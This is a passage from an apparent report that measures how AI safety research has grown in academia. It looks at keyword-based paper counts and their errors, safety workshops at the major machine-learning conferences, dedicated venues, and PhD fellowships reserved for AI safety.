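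The 28.8% figure also averages some odd changes. Fairness papers and security papers both nearly doubled in 2024, while privacy papers fell by 13% and transparency papers by 10%. Responsible AI fell from 13.8% of papers to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. These two conferences publish similar research, so a change in how the team collected or checked the papers seems more likely than interest falling sharply at one and more than doubling at the other. At AAAI, the share fell from 13.4% to 8.0% a year later.

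The two editions give the same totals for 2019 to 2024, overall and in every category, so Stanford apparently carried the old figures forward instead of repeating the search. If the keywords or the checkers changed for the 2026 edition, the change would affect only the 2025 figure, and part of the 19% growth would come from the new method.

The 2025 edition credited American authors with 669 papers in 2024 and Chinese authors with 268. The next edition raised these 2024 counts to 788 and 322 but left the world total unchanged. It also reported 394 American and 812 Chinese papers for 2025, which would mean that American output halved in a year when the conferences grew quickly. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. Chinese research has certainly grown, but a change in how the team matched authors to countries probably explains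 part of the reversal, as it did in Georgetown's data.

### Why papers in the narrow sense grew faster

Over the same two years, Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers in the narrow sense rose 263%, from 160 to 580. Three of their ten conferences are on language processing and are not covered by the AI Index, but the three-conference count, which includes only conferences the AI Index covers, rose slightly faster, from 101 to 370.

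The main reason for the gap is that the AI Index, like Georgetown's count, started from a much larger base. Suppose all 101 narrow papers from 2023 were among the 276 in its security and safety category, and the other 175 were on older subjects that did not grow. With 370 narrow papers in 2024, the category would have reached 545 papers, growing by 97% while the narrow papers inside it grew by 266%. The category's published growth was 89%. The real overlap is only partial, because the AI Index would put most interpretability papers under transparency. Adding privacy, fairness and transparency lowers the growth rate further.

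The choice of keywords also affects the count. The security list includes "safety", "attacks" and "red teaming", but no category includes "alignment", "jailbreak" or "reward hacking". A paper on training a model to follow human preferences would match only if it also contained one of the listed words. Alignment training makes up about a fifth of the narrow papers at the three conferences, so the count could miss many relevant papers. The human checkers saw only the papers that matched, so they could not have found the missing ones.

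As a measure of academic uptake, the AI Index count therefore both overstates and understates growth. The growth in its headline figure disappears when that figure is divided by the size of the conferences, and the count hides most of the growth in narrowly defined safety research.

### How changing errors distort a trend

The number of papers a search labels as safety depends on its recall, its false-positive rate and the size of the literature:

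measured count = recall × safety papers + false-positive rate × all other papers

Suppose a literature grows from 3,000 papers to 12,000 while safety papers remain 2% of it. Over the same period, the search's recall rises from 50% to 90% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 3%.

| | First year | Last year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 3,000 | 12,000 | 4-fold |
| Safety papers | 60 | 240 | 4-fold |
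| Safety papers found | 30 | 216 | 7.2-fold |
| Other papers labeled as safety | 29 | 353 | 12-fold |
| Measured count | 59 | 569 | 9.6-fold |
| Measured share | 2.0% | 4.7% | 2.4-fold |

The measured count rises almost tenfold, although the number of safety papers only quadrupled. Dividing by the total number of papers does not correct this, because the measured share more than doubles while the true share stays the same. The first year's total is nearly correct only because the 29 false positives nearly offset the 30 missed papers.

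If the error rates had not changed, the last year's count would have been 238. Better recall added 96 papers, and the higher false-positive rate added 235. Because there are 49 unrelated papers for every safety paper, a one-percentage-point rise in the false-positive rate adds as many papers as a 49-point rise in recall.

Having people check every match, as the AI Index team did, solves only part of the problem. In the example, perfect checkers would remove all the false positives, leaving 30 papers in the first year and 216 in the last. That 7.2-fold increase still overstates the growth, because the search finds a larger fraction of the safety papers in the last year.

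A keyword search with constant error rates can understate real growth. Suppose a conference accepts 10,000 papers every year, and the search finds 80% of the safety papers but also wrongly counts 5% of the others. If the number of safety papers doubles from 100 to 200, the count rises only 13%, from 575 to 650, because each total includes nearly 500 unrelated papers.

### What makes the errors change

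Recall, the share of relevant papers that a keyword list finds, changes when researchers adopt new words. A list taken from a 2025 survey of the field would include "jailbreak" and "scheming", so it would find recent papers more easily than older ones on similar problems and show false growth. A list written in 2019 would miss newer terms and show too little growth, or even a decline.

Outside AI safety, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) exaggerates the growth in natural science articles that use AI, because its search terms cover newer methods better than older ones. It searched for seven terms, including "large language model", "foundation model" and "generative AI", but no similar terms for older methods, such as "support vector machine". The search would miss a 2012 astronomy article that used a support vector machine but never mentioned "machine learning", and would almost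 certainly find a 2025 article that used a language model. Broad terms such as "neural network" reduce this error but don't remove it.

Adding terms to a list causes a similar problem if nobody searches the earlier years again with the new list. Lightcast, which supplies the AI Index with data on job advertisements, added 24 skills to a list of more than 300 for the 2026 edition. An advertisement counts as an AI job if it mentions any skill on the list, so each addition can only raise the count.

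A keyword count can also grow because authors relabel existing work. Suppose a group has studied noisy training data for ten years and begins its latest abstract by saying that reliable learning is essential for AI safety. The experiments are the same, but the paper now matches a safety keyword. If the count is meant to cover only safety in the narrow sense, the paper is a new false positive. If it is meant to cover safety broadly, the group's earlier papers also qualified but were missed, so the new wording raises recall.

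Researchers can relabel their work in good faith. They describe it in terms that referees and funders currently care about, and some discover that an old method solves a new problem. The new label may even be the first sign that a group is moving toward safety research. But counting every relabeled paper as safety research will date that move too early, or record one that never happens.

The AI Index team found a related error in its figures for American government spending on AI. It searches the descriptions of grants and contracts for AI terms, and it used to count every payment under any award that matched. Agencies then began adding AI work to awards they had made years before. If an agency gave a university $10 million for software in 2018 and added $1 million of AI work in 2024, the old method would have counted all $11 million as AI spending. The estimates for past years therefore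 kept rising. For the 2026 edition, the team counted only payments made after the AI terms appeared. Stanford HAI says this lowered the estimated total, especially for the earliest years, but preserved the trend.

A keyword count can rise as the literature grows, even if the search's error rates stay the same. If a conference had no safety papers, a search with a 1% false-positive rate would still label 30 of 3,000 papers as safety research. If the conference grew to 12,000 papers, the search would label 120, and the counts alone would suggest that safety research had quadrupled.

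Counting preprints together with published papers can also create false growth. If 10% of papers appear in both forms at the start of a period and 40% at the end, 100 papers produce 110 records in the first year and 140 in the last, so the count grows by 27% even though the number of papers is the same. Removing records with identical titles helps, but authors often change a title after review. The AI Index avoids this problem because it counts only papers accepted at conferences.

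AI-assisted writing can raise the number of papers without bringing anyone new into the field. Suppose 100 safety researchers each write two papers a year, and AI tools let each of them write three. The count rises by 50%, but there are still only 100 researchers. Better keywords would not help, because the extra papers are real safety papers. If researchers in every subject speed up equally, safety's share of all papers stays the same. If safety researchers adopt the tools sooner, which is plausible because many of them study language models, the share rises as well.

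This effect can inflate preprint counts more than conference counts, because conferences can reject the extra papers and preprint servers have far weaker limits. AI tools may also change the wording of abstracts. If they tend to add phrases such as "safe and trustworthy", any keyword list that includes those words will have a higher false-positive rate. A rise in the number of papers could come from faster writing or a larger field, so it is useful to count the number of different authors as well.

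### Two other search rules

Two studies covered earlier used much shorter lists than the AI Index, and both relied heavily on a second step to remove unrelated papers.

| | AI Index | Strauss and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms | About 60 words and phrases in four categories | Any one of 23 terms | A word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" |
| Other words required | None | A generative AI term | An AI term and a term for a stage of a system's life |
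| Papers searched | Six conferences | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions | Two research indexes |
| Second step | People checked the matches | A language model checked the matches | The authors screened abstracts, then read full papers |

The 23 terms that Strauss and colleagues used include "control", "risk", "testing" and "evaluation". About half of their 9,439 papers matched, and a language model then cut the matches to 1,178. They describe this cut as about two-thirds, but cutting half of 9,439 to 1,178 removes three-quarters. If the model's decisions were correct, the keywords wrongly matched between 29% and 43% of the unrelated papers, depending on which figure is right. The keyword list was broad enough that it probably missed few relevant papers, but almost all the precision came from the language model. Any trend in the final count therefore depends on whether the model applied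 the same standard to abstracts from 2020 and 2024.

Strauss and colleagues' starting set could also create false growth. They included a university paper only if its title or abstract mentioned a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". As in the conference counts, a group that moved from image classifiers to chatbots would usually appear only after the move. For Anthropic and OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues instead counted all research on the companies' websites as generative AI, except product promotions, descriptions of released models and duplicates. The companies' early work was therefore more likely to be included than the universities'.

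Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for word stems that were already common before 2016, which makes their search less sensitive to new vocabulary. As a result, many of the papers they found are about older kinds of reliability. The largest group deals with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, such as an agent that tampers with its own reward. Their yearly totals have grown since 2016, but they searched on November 1, 2023, so the last year is incomplete. Its total also leaves out papers that are discovered late, as do the 2020 figures in the hand-picked bibliography.

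Reading the papers removed most of the accidental matches, but one exclusion rule makes this review sensitive to relabeling. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. Two papers with the same experiments could therefore be treated differently, as with the test of motive in the hand-picked bibliography. If authors mention safety as a motivation more often each year, the number of included papers will rise even when every reader applies the rule perfectly.

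### Checks that would expose false growth

The most direct check is to measure the error rates separately for each year. Researchers would draw a random sample of papers from every year and have people label them under one written definition, without seeing the year or whether the paper matched a keyword. They would then use each year's recall and false-positive rate to correct its count:

safety papers = (measured count − false-positive rate × all papers) / (recall − false-positive rate)

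For the last year of the worked example, this gives (569 − 360) / 0.87, or 240, the correct number. But the correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the sample put that rate at 2.5% instead of 3%, the result would be 307, and at 3.5% it would be 172. Measuring a 3% rate to within half a percentage point requires labeling about 4,500 unrelated papers, more than most studies could manage.

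Reading all the matches and a sample of the unmatched papers takes less work. Reading the 569 matches in the example would remove the false positives. The missed papers are harder to find, since there are 30 among the 2,941 unmatched papers in the first year and 24 among the 11,431 in the last. Random samples of 1,000 unmatched papers would contain about ten missed papers in the first year and two in the last. Those numbers would be too small for a precise correction, but they would be a warning that recall had improved.

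Labels can drift because people and language models may interpret the same definition differently over time. To detect this, each new edition of a count could mix a few hundred papers from earlier editions with the new ones. If labelers now accept old papers that earlier labelers rejected, part of the apparent growth comes from the change in judgment.

Running an old keyword list and a new one over every year shows how much the measured growth depends on vocabulary. Suppose that, with false positives removed, a list written in 2019 shows threefold growth and one written in 2025 shows eightfold growth. The true figure is likely to lie between the two, because the old list probably misses a growing share of recent papers and the new one probably misses many early ones. Publishing the growth for each keyword also helps, because a rise that comes mostly from "safety" and "security" deserves more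 suspicion than one spread across terms such as "reward hacking" that have few other uses.

Relabeling requires a different test, because the misleading words are in the abstract. Reviewers could compare pairs of papers by the same group, one from before 2022 and one from after, looking only at the methods and experiments. If they cannot tell which paper the group called safety research, the group has probably changed how it describes its work more than the work itself.

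When the counting method changes, publishers should recount every year with the new one, as the AI Index team did for government spending but apparently not for conference papers. If that is too much work, counting one year both ways would show how much of the next rise comes from the new method.

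## Safety workshops at the major machine-learning conferences

Workshop lists are short enough for one person to read, so counting safety workshops doesn't require keywords or a classifier. NeurIPS, for example, accepted about 400 workshops from 2021 to 2026. Workshops also provide a different kind of evidence from papers, because several researchers must think a subject deserves its own day, find speakers and persuade the conference to give them a room that other groups wanted.

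### A rule for counting workshops

Most of the official lists contain only titles, so the counts below classify workshops by title to treat every year alike. A workshop is about safety in the broad sense if its title mentions the safety, security, robustness, reliability, monitoring, interpretability, fairness, trustworthiness, alignment or governance of AI systems. Close equivalents also count, such as red-teaming, regulation, social responsibility and distribution shift (a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on). Privacy is excluded, as it is in Georgetown's definition.

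The narrow rule also requires the title's main theme to be alignment, misuse, security, governance, the inner workings of models, or safety itself. It must concern general-purpose models, agents or AI as a whole, rather than one application such as medicine. Workshops on fairness, general trustworthiness and ordinary reliability therefore count only in the broad sense.

"Alignment" counts as safety research only when it refers to human values or intentions. The ICLR 2026 program includes a workshop on representational alignment, which compares the internal patterns of AI systems with those of brains. The workshop's organizers counted 688 submissions on that subject to ICLR 2026, up from 303 two years earlier. Anyone searching only for the keyword "alignment" could mistake this growth of 51% a year for growth in safety research.

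### NeurIPS workshops from 2021 to 2026

NeurIPS workshop chairs usually announce how many proposals they received. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Workshops* (Goldenberg, Nakashole et al., 2021) reported 131 proposals and 60 acceptances. The announcements for 2022 (Sedghi, Lin et al., 2022), 2023 (Lin, Lourentzou et al., 2023) and 2024 (Salim, Han et al., 2024) give the figures for those years. The 2025 conference met in two cities, with 55 workshops on the program in San Diego and eight in Mexico City (NeurIPS, 2025). For 2026, NeurIPS accepted 102 workshops across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026).

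| Year | Valid proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Safety, narrow | Safety, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 131 | 60 | 46% | 0 | 7 (12%) |
| 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% | 1 (2%) | 8 (14%) |
| 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% | 1 (2%) | 8 (14%) |
| 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% | 4 (7%) | 12 (21%) |
| 2025 | – | 63 | – | 4 (6%) | 9 (14%) |
| 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% | 5 (5%) | 18 (18%) |

The broad figures include the narrow ones. The 2022 shares are out of 59 workshops, because Sedghi and colleagues listed only 60 of the 63 and marked one of those as cancelled.

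These are the workshops that meet the narrow rule:

| Year | Workshops |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Machine Learning Safety |
| 2023 | Multi-Agent Security |
| 2024 | Red Teaming GenAI; Pluralistic Alignment; Safe Generative AI; Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents |
| 2025 | Mechanistic Interpretability; CogInterp (interpreting cognition in deep learning models); Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI; Lock-LLM (preventing unauthorized use of language models) |
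| 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Foundations of Language Model Security; Interpretability as a Science; Interpretability for Discovery; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems |

The narrow count jumped in 2024, as did main-track safety papers. After that, safety's share of papers kept rising, but its share of NeurIPS workshops fell from 7% to 5%.

Up to 2025, all the growth in the broad count came from narrow workshops. Without them, the broad count was 7, 7, 7, 8 and 5 for the years 2021 to 2025. It rose to 13 in 2026, but there were far more slots that year, and 13 of 102 is about the same share as in 2021.

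The numbers are small, and several workshops could have been classified differently. Cooperative AI (2021) is closely tied to safety research, but its title matches neither rule. The workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, which ran in 2023 and 2024, counts only as broad, as do Interpretable AI (2024) and Child Safety in AI (2026). Moving these and the three other closest cases into the narrow group gives 1, 2, 2, 6, 5 and 7 workshops for the six years. The number still jumps in 2024, and the share still doesn't grow afterwards.

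Safety had a slightly larger presence at the other two conferences in 2026. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists 43 workshops, of which four meet the narrow rule and nine meet the broad one. At ICLR, one of the 40 workshops meets the narrow rule and eight meet the broad one. Across the three conferences, 10 of the 185 listed slots (5%) meet the narrow rule and 35 (19%) meet the broad one.

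Two other workshop series, SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI (both general AI conferences), began in 2019, earlier than most of these. They shared several organizers and drew on safety engineering, the discipline behind safety cases, as well as on AI research. Including them would raise the starting count above zero, although much of their work is on the reliability of particular systems.

### How conferences choose workshops

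Space limits the number of workshops at in-person conferences. ICLR (2026) says it accepted 40 proposals because of the number of rooms at its Rio de Janeiro venue. NeurIPS (2026) told applicants that Paris and Atlanta could each host 9 to 13 workshops a day, or at most 26 over two days. It eventually accepted 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. In 2021, when NeurIPS was online, the limit was the number of events the organizers could stream at once.

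Workshop proposals have increased much faster than the number of places. ICLR accepted 26 of 51 proposals in 2023, according to *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* by Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues. In 2026 it accepted 40 of 151. At ICML, proposals rose from about 150 in 2025 to 247 in 2026, for 44 places. At NeurIPS, proposals almost doubled between 2022 and 2024, but the number of workshops fell from 63 to 56.

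A raw count of accepted workshops therefore understates growing interest in a subject. If 10% of NeurIPS proposals had been about safety in both 2022 and 2024, and these had been accepted at the average rate, safety proposals would have risen from about 11 to 20, while accepted safety workshops would have fallen from six to between five and six.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of demand. If narrow workshops were accepted at each year's average rate, the one accepted in 2022 came from about two proposals, the four in 2024 from about 15, and the five in 2026 from about 22. Accepted workshops rose fivefold from 2022 to 2026, but proposals may have risen more than tenfold. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two because it starts from a single workshop.

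Dividing by the number of slots corrects for this only if safety proposals are accepted as often as others. They may not be, because the chairs deliberately spread places across subjects. Neu and Paquette, who made all the ICML decisions themselves, first cut the 247 proposals to about 70 by removing those with unconfirmed speakers, a vague division of work among organizers or little relevance to the conference. They thought any of the 70 would have made a great workshop. They then grouped these by topic, compared the proposals within each group and chose 44 over several video calls. They acknowledge that these last decisions were partly a matter of taste.

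This procedure puts proposals on popular subjects at a disadvantage. At least 60 of the ICML proposals had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title, but only eight of the 43 listed workshops mention agents. That is an acceptance rate of about 13% at most, compared with 19% for all other subjects. No conference publishes a similar figure for safety. But if the chairs want only one or two interpretability workshops, the count will stay there however many groups apply. Referees judge a paper mostly on its own merits, and a conference can accept hundreds on the same subject. This difference could plausibly explain why safety's share of workshops stopped rising while its share of papers kept rising.

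NeurIPS relies more on outside reviewers. For 2026 it invited 1,021 people and recruited 353, and at least two reviewed each proposal. But the chairs there did not choose by scores alone either, since they also wanted a balance of research areas, theory and applications. ICLR's chairs tried to keep the same topics, speakers and organizers from recurring across workshops. Past success does not guarantee a place. Lin and colleagues listed relying too heavily on it among the common faults of proposals, and Neu and Paquette sometimes chose a new group to cover a subject over the one that had run the earlier workshop.

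### Four workshops over ten years

The workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild took place at ICML in New York in June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, and again at NeurIPS that December. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, was one of the organizers. The workshop addressed how to make a system behave well, or at least detect that it is failing, in conditions its training did not cover. Its title does not include the term "AI safety", so under the rules above it would count only in the broad sense. Counting by title therefore gives too late a start date for safety workshops in the narrow sense.

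By 2022 organizers could be more direct about safety. That year's NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, whose organizers included Dan Hendrycks and Dawn Song, covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring included detecting Trojans, hidden flaws that make a network suddenly change its behavior under certain conditions. Alignment included keeping agents from pursuing harmful subgoals and making them accept correction. Systemic safety meant using machine learning to reduce wider risks, for example through better cyberdefense. About half of the program would also have suited a workshop on reliability.

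The workshop took place on December 9, 2022, nine days after the release of ChatGPT, but NeurIPS had accepted it months earlier. This is evidence that some interest in the subject came before the chatbot boom, though one online workshop among 63 is also consistent with slow uptake until then. The workshop was one of 15 held virtually that year. Lin and colleagues dropped the virtual day in 2023, so any successor would have had to compete for a room, and no workshop with that name appears on later NeurIPS lists.

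Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior, had its first dedicated workshop at ICML in 2024. A second followed at NeurIPS in December 2025, with 12 organizers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard. *Call for Papers Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025* (Neel Nanda, 2025) invited papers of up to four or nine pages that help people understand neural networks through their internal states. Papers did not have to show any connection to safety, which makes the workshop easy for an ordinary university group to join but harder to interpret as a sign of concern about dangerous AI.

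The mechanistic interpretability workshop was at NeurIPS in 2025 and returned to ICML in July 2026. NeurIPS 2025 also hosted CogInterp, which applies ideas from cognitive science to the same models. NeurIPS 2026 has no workshop with "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, but it has two others on the subject, Interpretability as a Science and Interpretability for Discovery. In a search of NeurIPS workshop titles for the exact phrase, the subject would appear in 2025 and disappear in 2026, even though the number of workshops on it stayed the same.

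The workshop Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond began at ICLR in April 2026. Song was again an organizer, along with Chenguang Wang, Ruoxi Jia and five others. The organizers argued that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, create new dangers because they can take irreversible actions in the real world. They described the workshop as the first dedicated venue for the subject, although NeurIPS had hosted Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents in 2024. The second edition was held at ICML in July, and the third is due at NeurIPS in Sydney in December 2026.

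Agents in the Wild fills three of the 10 narrow slots in 2026, which suggests that the conferences see strong demand. It also means that those slots represent only eight different workshops, so adding conferences together counts some workshops more than once. Trustworthy AI for Good similarly appears twice in the broad count. A series that combines conferences should report both the slots and the number of distinct workshops.

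### Size, titles and money

The number of workshop slots is a crude measure, because each workshop counts as one regardless of its size. The organizers of a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on time series reported 99 submissions and more than 500 participants. An ICLR 2025 workshop on world models, which predict how an environment will change, had more than 1,500 participants. In its guidance, NeurIPS (2022) asked returning workshops to tell the chairs how many submissions, accepted papers and attendees they had last time. Publishing those figures would let researchers measure growth within a subject even when the number of workshops cannot rise.

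Workshop organizers change their titles as the field changes. A workshop on algorithmic fairness appeared at NeurIPS every year from 2021 to 2024, each time with a different angle, such as causality or metrics. In 2026 one appeared at ICLR under the title Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems. It counts as broad under the rule above, but it would count as a new narrow workshop under a looser rule that accepted any mention of alignment. The organizers give a substantive reason for the new title, arguing that methods designed for simple predictions no longer suffice for agents.

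Workshops can also cover safety research without mentioning it in their titles. Reliable ML from Unreliable Data, at NeurIPS in 2025, covered missing data, distribution shift and jailbreaks, in which users trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. ICML (2026) describes a workshop that aims to bring AI safety researchers together with people who work on governance and on AI for social good. Classifying such workshops by their descriptions would be more accurate, but older lists often lack descriptions, and using them only for recent years would exaggerate growth.

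Outside money can affect which workshops happen. NeurIPS (2026) gives each accepted workshop a room and some free registrations but no travel funding, and notes that some past workshops raised money elsewhere to bring in speakers. A safety funder that pays for speakers can help organizers assemble the kind of confirmed speaker list that ICML's chairs looked for, although the chairs still decide which workshops to accept. A sponsored workshop is weaker evidence of spontaneous academic interest than one that university researchers organized without outside funding. The conference lists name organizers but not sponsors, so a count based on them can't distinguish sponsored workshops from unsponsored ones.

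Counting organizers is a poor substitute for counting workshops. Eighteen people organized the 2025 workshop on Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models in Mexico City, and some of them were also on other workshop teams at the same conference. For 2026, NeurIPS limited each team to eight people and each person to two proposals, so the number of organizers could fall even if interest did not.

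Adding workshop papers to main-track papers would count some work twice, as would adding preprints. For example, the ICLR 2026 workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* treats accepted papers as non-archival, meaning they don't count as formal publications and authors can still submit the work to a main track.

### Conferences and tracks devoted to safety

A workshop lasts a day and its organizers must compete for a slot again each year, whereas a standing conference or a permanent track gives researchers a predictable deadline and, usually, a publication that hiring committees recognize.

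SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, is the longest-running of the new conferences and first met in 2023. It covers privacy, fairness, attacks on models and the security of language models, so it counts as a safety conference in the broad sense. Roytburg and Miller's collection, which runs to 2025, contains 130 SaTML papers, or an average of about 43 for each of the first three meetings. NeurIPS accepted more than 100 times that average in its main track in 2025.

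The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later. It covers both sides of the divide that Roytburg and Miller studied, and includes policy specialists as well as technical researchers. This breadth makes it a useful meeting place, but also makes total attendance or submissions a poor measure of university research on alignment.

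AAAI instead added a special track on AI alignment to its 2025 conference. Papers in the track go through full review and appear in the conference proceedings, so an author can reach an audience interested in alignment and also get a publication that counts toward a job. This probably matters more for academic uptake than another workshop would, because a large general conference has made alignment one of its categories for papers.

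These venues make the workshop count harder to interpret. A group that would once have proposed an alignment workshop may now send its papers to AAAI's track or to SaTML, which would lower the count even as the field became more established. Such moves could explain part of the flat share since 2024, but the new venues are still too small to explain much of it.

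## PhD funding reserved for AI safety

Funders who reserve PhD money for AI safety make a longer commitment to the subject than those who fund a one-day workshop, because a PhD student needs several years of pay. Five programs have regularly reserved such money: two American fellowships, two British training centers and a newer fellowship on cooperation between AI systems. Their records are a poor match for the growth in safety papers, because by 2026 two of the five had stopped taking applications and a third had run out of places of its own.

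### Two American fellowships

Open Philanthropy, the donor now called Coefficient Giving, named five classes of AI fellows between 2018 and 2022. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, invited current and incoming PhD students to apply for the last class. Fellows received tuition and fees, $40,000 a year to live on, and $10,000 a year for research expenses, for up to five years with a chance of renewal.

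The numbers below come from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) and the donor's announcements for 2020, 2021 and 2022. Good Ventures is the foundation that paid for the grants.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | more than 180 | 7 | $1.1 million |
| 2019 | more than 175 | 8 | $2.3 million |
| 2020 | more than 380 | 10 | $2.3 million |
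| 2021 | 397 | 5 | $1.3 million |
| 2022 | – | 11 | $1.8 million |

The published figures for 2021 are inconsistent. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows and $1.0 million but published profiles of five people. Good Ventures reported five fellows and $1.3 million, which are probably the corrected figures. They bring the program's total to 41 people supported for about $9 million.

Applications more than doubled between the 2019 and 2020 classes, well before ChatGPT, while the number of fellows rose only from eight to ten. Because the number of fellows depended mainly on how many Open Philanthropy chose to support, applications are a better guide to interest, though not to interest in safety alone. Open Philanthropy selected for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and a wish to focus on the long-term effects of AI, and it let fellows decide which research was most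 valuable. Some of the 41 fellows would not count as safety researchers in the narrow sense. Daniel Kunin, in the 2022 class, studied the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

A fellow's class year can also differ from the year the PhD began. Adam Gleave was in his fifth year when he joined the 2022 class, and Cassidy Laidlaw deferred his fellowship to 2023. Five years at the advertised rate would cost $250,000 before tuition, more than the average award in most classes, so many fellows probably received support for only part of their degree.

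The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, chose its first Vitalik Buterin PhD fellows for 2022. The fellowship's terms were almost the same: tuition and fees for five years, $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and a $10,000 research fund. But the selection rule was much stricter. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, applicants had to plan research on AI existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. Interpretability research qualifies only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause such a catastrophe.

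In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 17 fellows: eight in the class of 2022, two in each of the next three classes, and three in 2026. The small rise in 2026 comes from Yawen Duan, whom the institute listed in August as a 2023 fellow at Cambridge and in October as a 2026 fellow at Oxford. Changed dates caused the same problem in Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, but they matter more here because adding one fellow to a class of two increases it by half.

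Five of Open Philanthropy's 11 fellows in 2022 were also Buterin fellows, and the two funders split the costs of those five equally. The two classes had 14 people in total, although adding their sizes gives 19.

Neither fellowship is open now. Open Philanthropy's list of classes ends with 2022. The Future of Life Institute took no applications in the fall of 2026 and has given no date for resuming. According to its *Fellowships* page, the pause also covers its other awards, including PhD fellowships on AI governance in the United States and China.

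### British centers and the Cooperative AI fellowship

Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), pays for centers for doctoral training (CDTs), which admit a group of students each year and teach them together. King's College London announced a center in Safe and Trusted AI, run with Imperial College London, in 2019 (*King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*). *At least 12 PhD studentships available* (Toni, 2020) promised at least 12 funded students a year for four more years, and Meroño Peñuela advertised 12 places for October 2022. In October 2023, the center welcomed 20 students in its fifth cohort (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023).

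Some of the 20 may have been "aligned" students, who join a center's training but are funded from elsewhere. For 2024, the center advertised at least four places, all of them aligned and all at King's. *Apply Now*, its guide for applicants, put the usual tax-free stipend at £21,237. Applicants normally needed a first-class degree and had to write a research proposal for a listed project or one of their own. International students could make up no more than 30% of the cohort.

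The center covers AI safety in the broad sense. Its *PhD programme* concentrates on symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules and models that people can inspect and verify. A student could complete the programme without studying a frontier language model. The first cohort worked on neural network verification and safe exploration, but also on crowd and swarm behavior.

York's center, SAINTS, focuses on safety assurance, which means producing evidence that a system is safe and stays safe in use. The University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023) describes it as one of 12 centers that shared £117 million. The others covered subjects such as healthcare, agriculture and the environment. York planned to take 12 students a year for five years, across computer science, philosophy, sociology, law and economics. This matches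 the total of 60 students in UKRI's summary (2023). The center is still running. Most of its subject falls outside the narrow sense of AI safety, since a typical problem is how to keep a self-driving system safe as its makers give it more control.

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems can work well with each other and with people, and on failures such as secret collusion between AI systems. It received 177 applications for its first PhD fellowships (*Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). For the next round, it received 240 applications and chose 14 fellows (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). One of these fellows will look for the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly.

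The fellowship changed between those rounds. In the first, the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition, and renewed the award each year if the student kept working on cooperative AI. In the second, only some exceptional candidates received money for living costs. The *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, open until December 20, 2026, advertises budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing. The number of fellows could therefore rise even as the foundation pays living costs for fewer students.

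### Places by year

The table shows the five programs together. A dash means a program had no class that year, and a question mark means the figure is missing. The last column counts people with two fellowships only once.

| Year | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | Safe and Trusted AI | York | Cooperative AI | Known total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | – | – | – | – | 7 |
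| 2019 | 8 | – | ? | – | – | 8 or more |
| 2020 | 10 | – | ? | – | – | 10 or more |
| 2021 | 5 | – | 12 (planned) | – | – | 17 |
| 2022 | 11 | 8 | 12 (planned) | – | – | 26 |
| 2023 | – | 2 | 20 | – | – | 22 |
| 2024 | – | 2 | 4 (aligned, minimum) | 12 (planned) | – | 18 |
| 2025 | – | 2 | ? | 12 (planned) | ? | 14 or more |
| 2026 | – | 3 | ? | 12 (planned) | 14 | 29 or more |

These totals combine planned and actual students, and they use both narrow and broad definitions of AI safety. The 2026 figure also includes Cooperative AI fellows who may receive no stipend. Without them, the known total is 15.

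The two American fellowships come closest to the narrow sense. Together they had 14 fellows in 2022 and two in 2025. Over the same period, safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 48 to 744. Counting only fellowships would therefore give the misleading impression that safety research at universities had declined sharply.

They are also a tiny part of doctoral training. American universities award more than 2,000 computer science doctorates a year. Nine of the 14 fellows in 2022 were at American universities, which equals less than half of one percent of that number. If a fifth of those doctorates were in AI, the nine would equal about 2% of the AI doctorates. Britain awards very roughly 1,000 computing doctorates a year, and the 20 students who joined the Safe and Trusted AI center in 2023 equal about 2% of that number. These comparisons give only a sense of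 scale, because they compare students entering a program with students finishing one.

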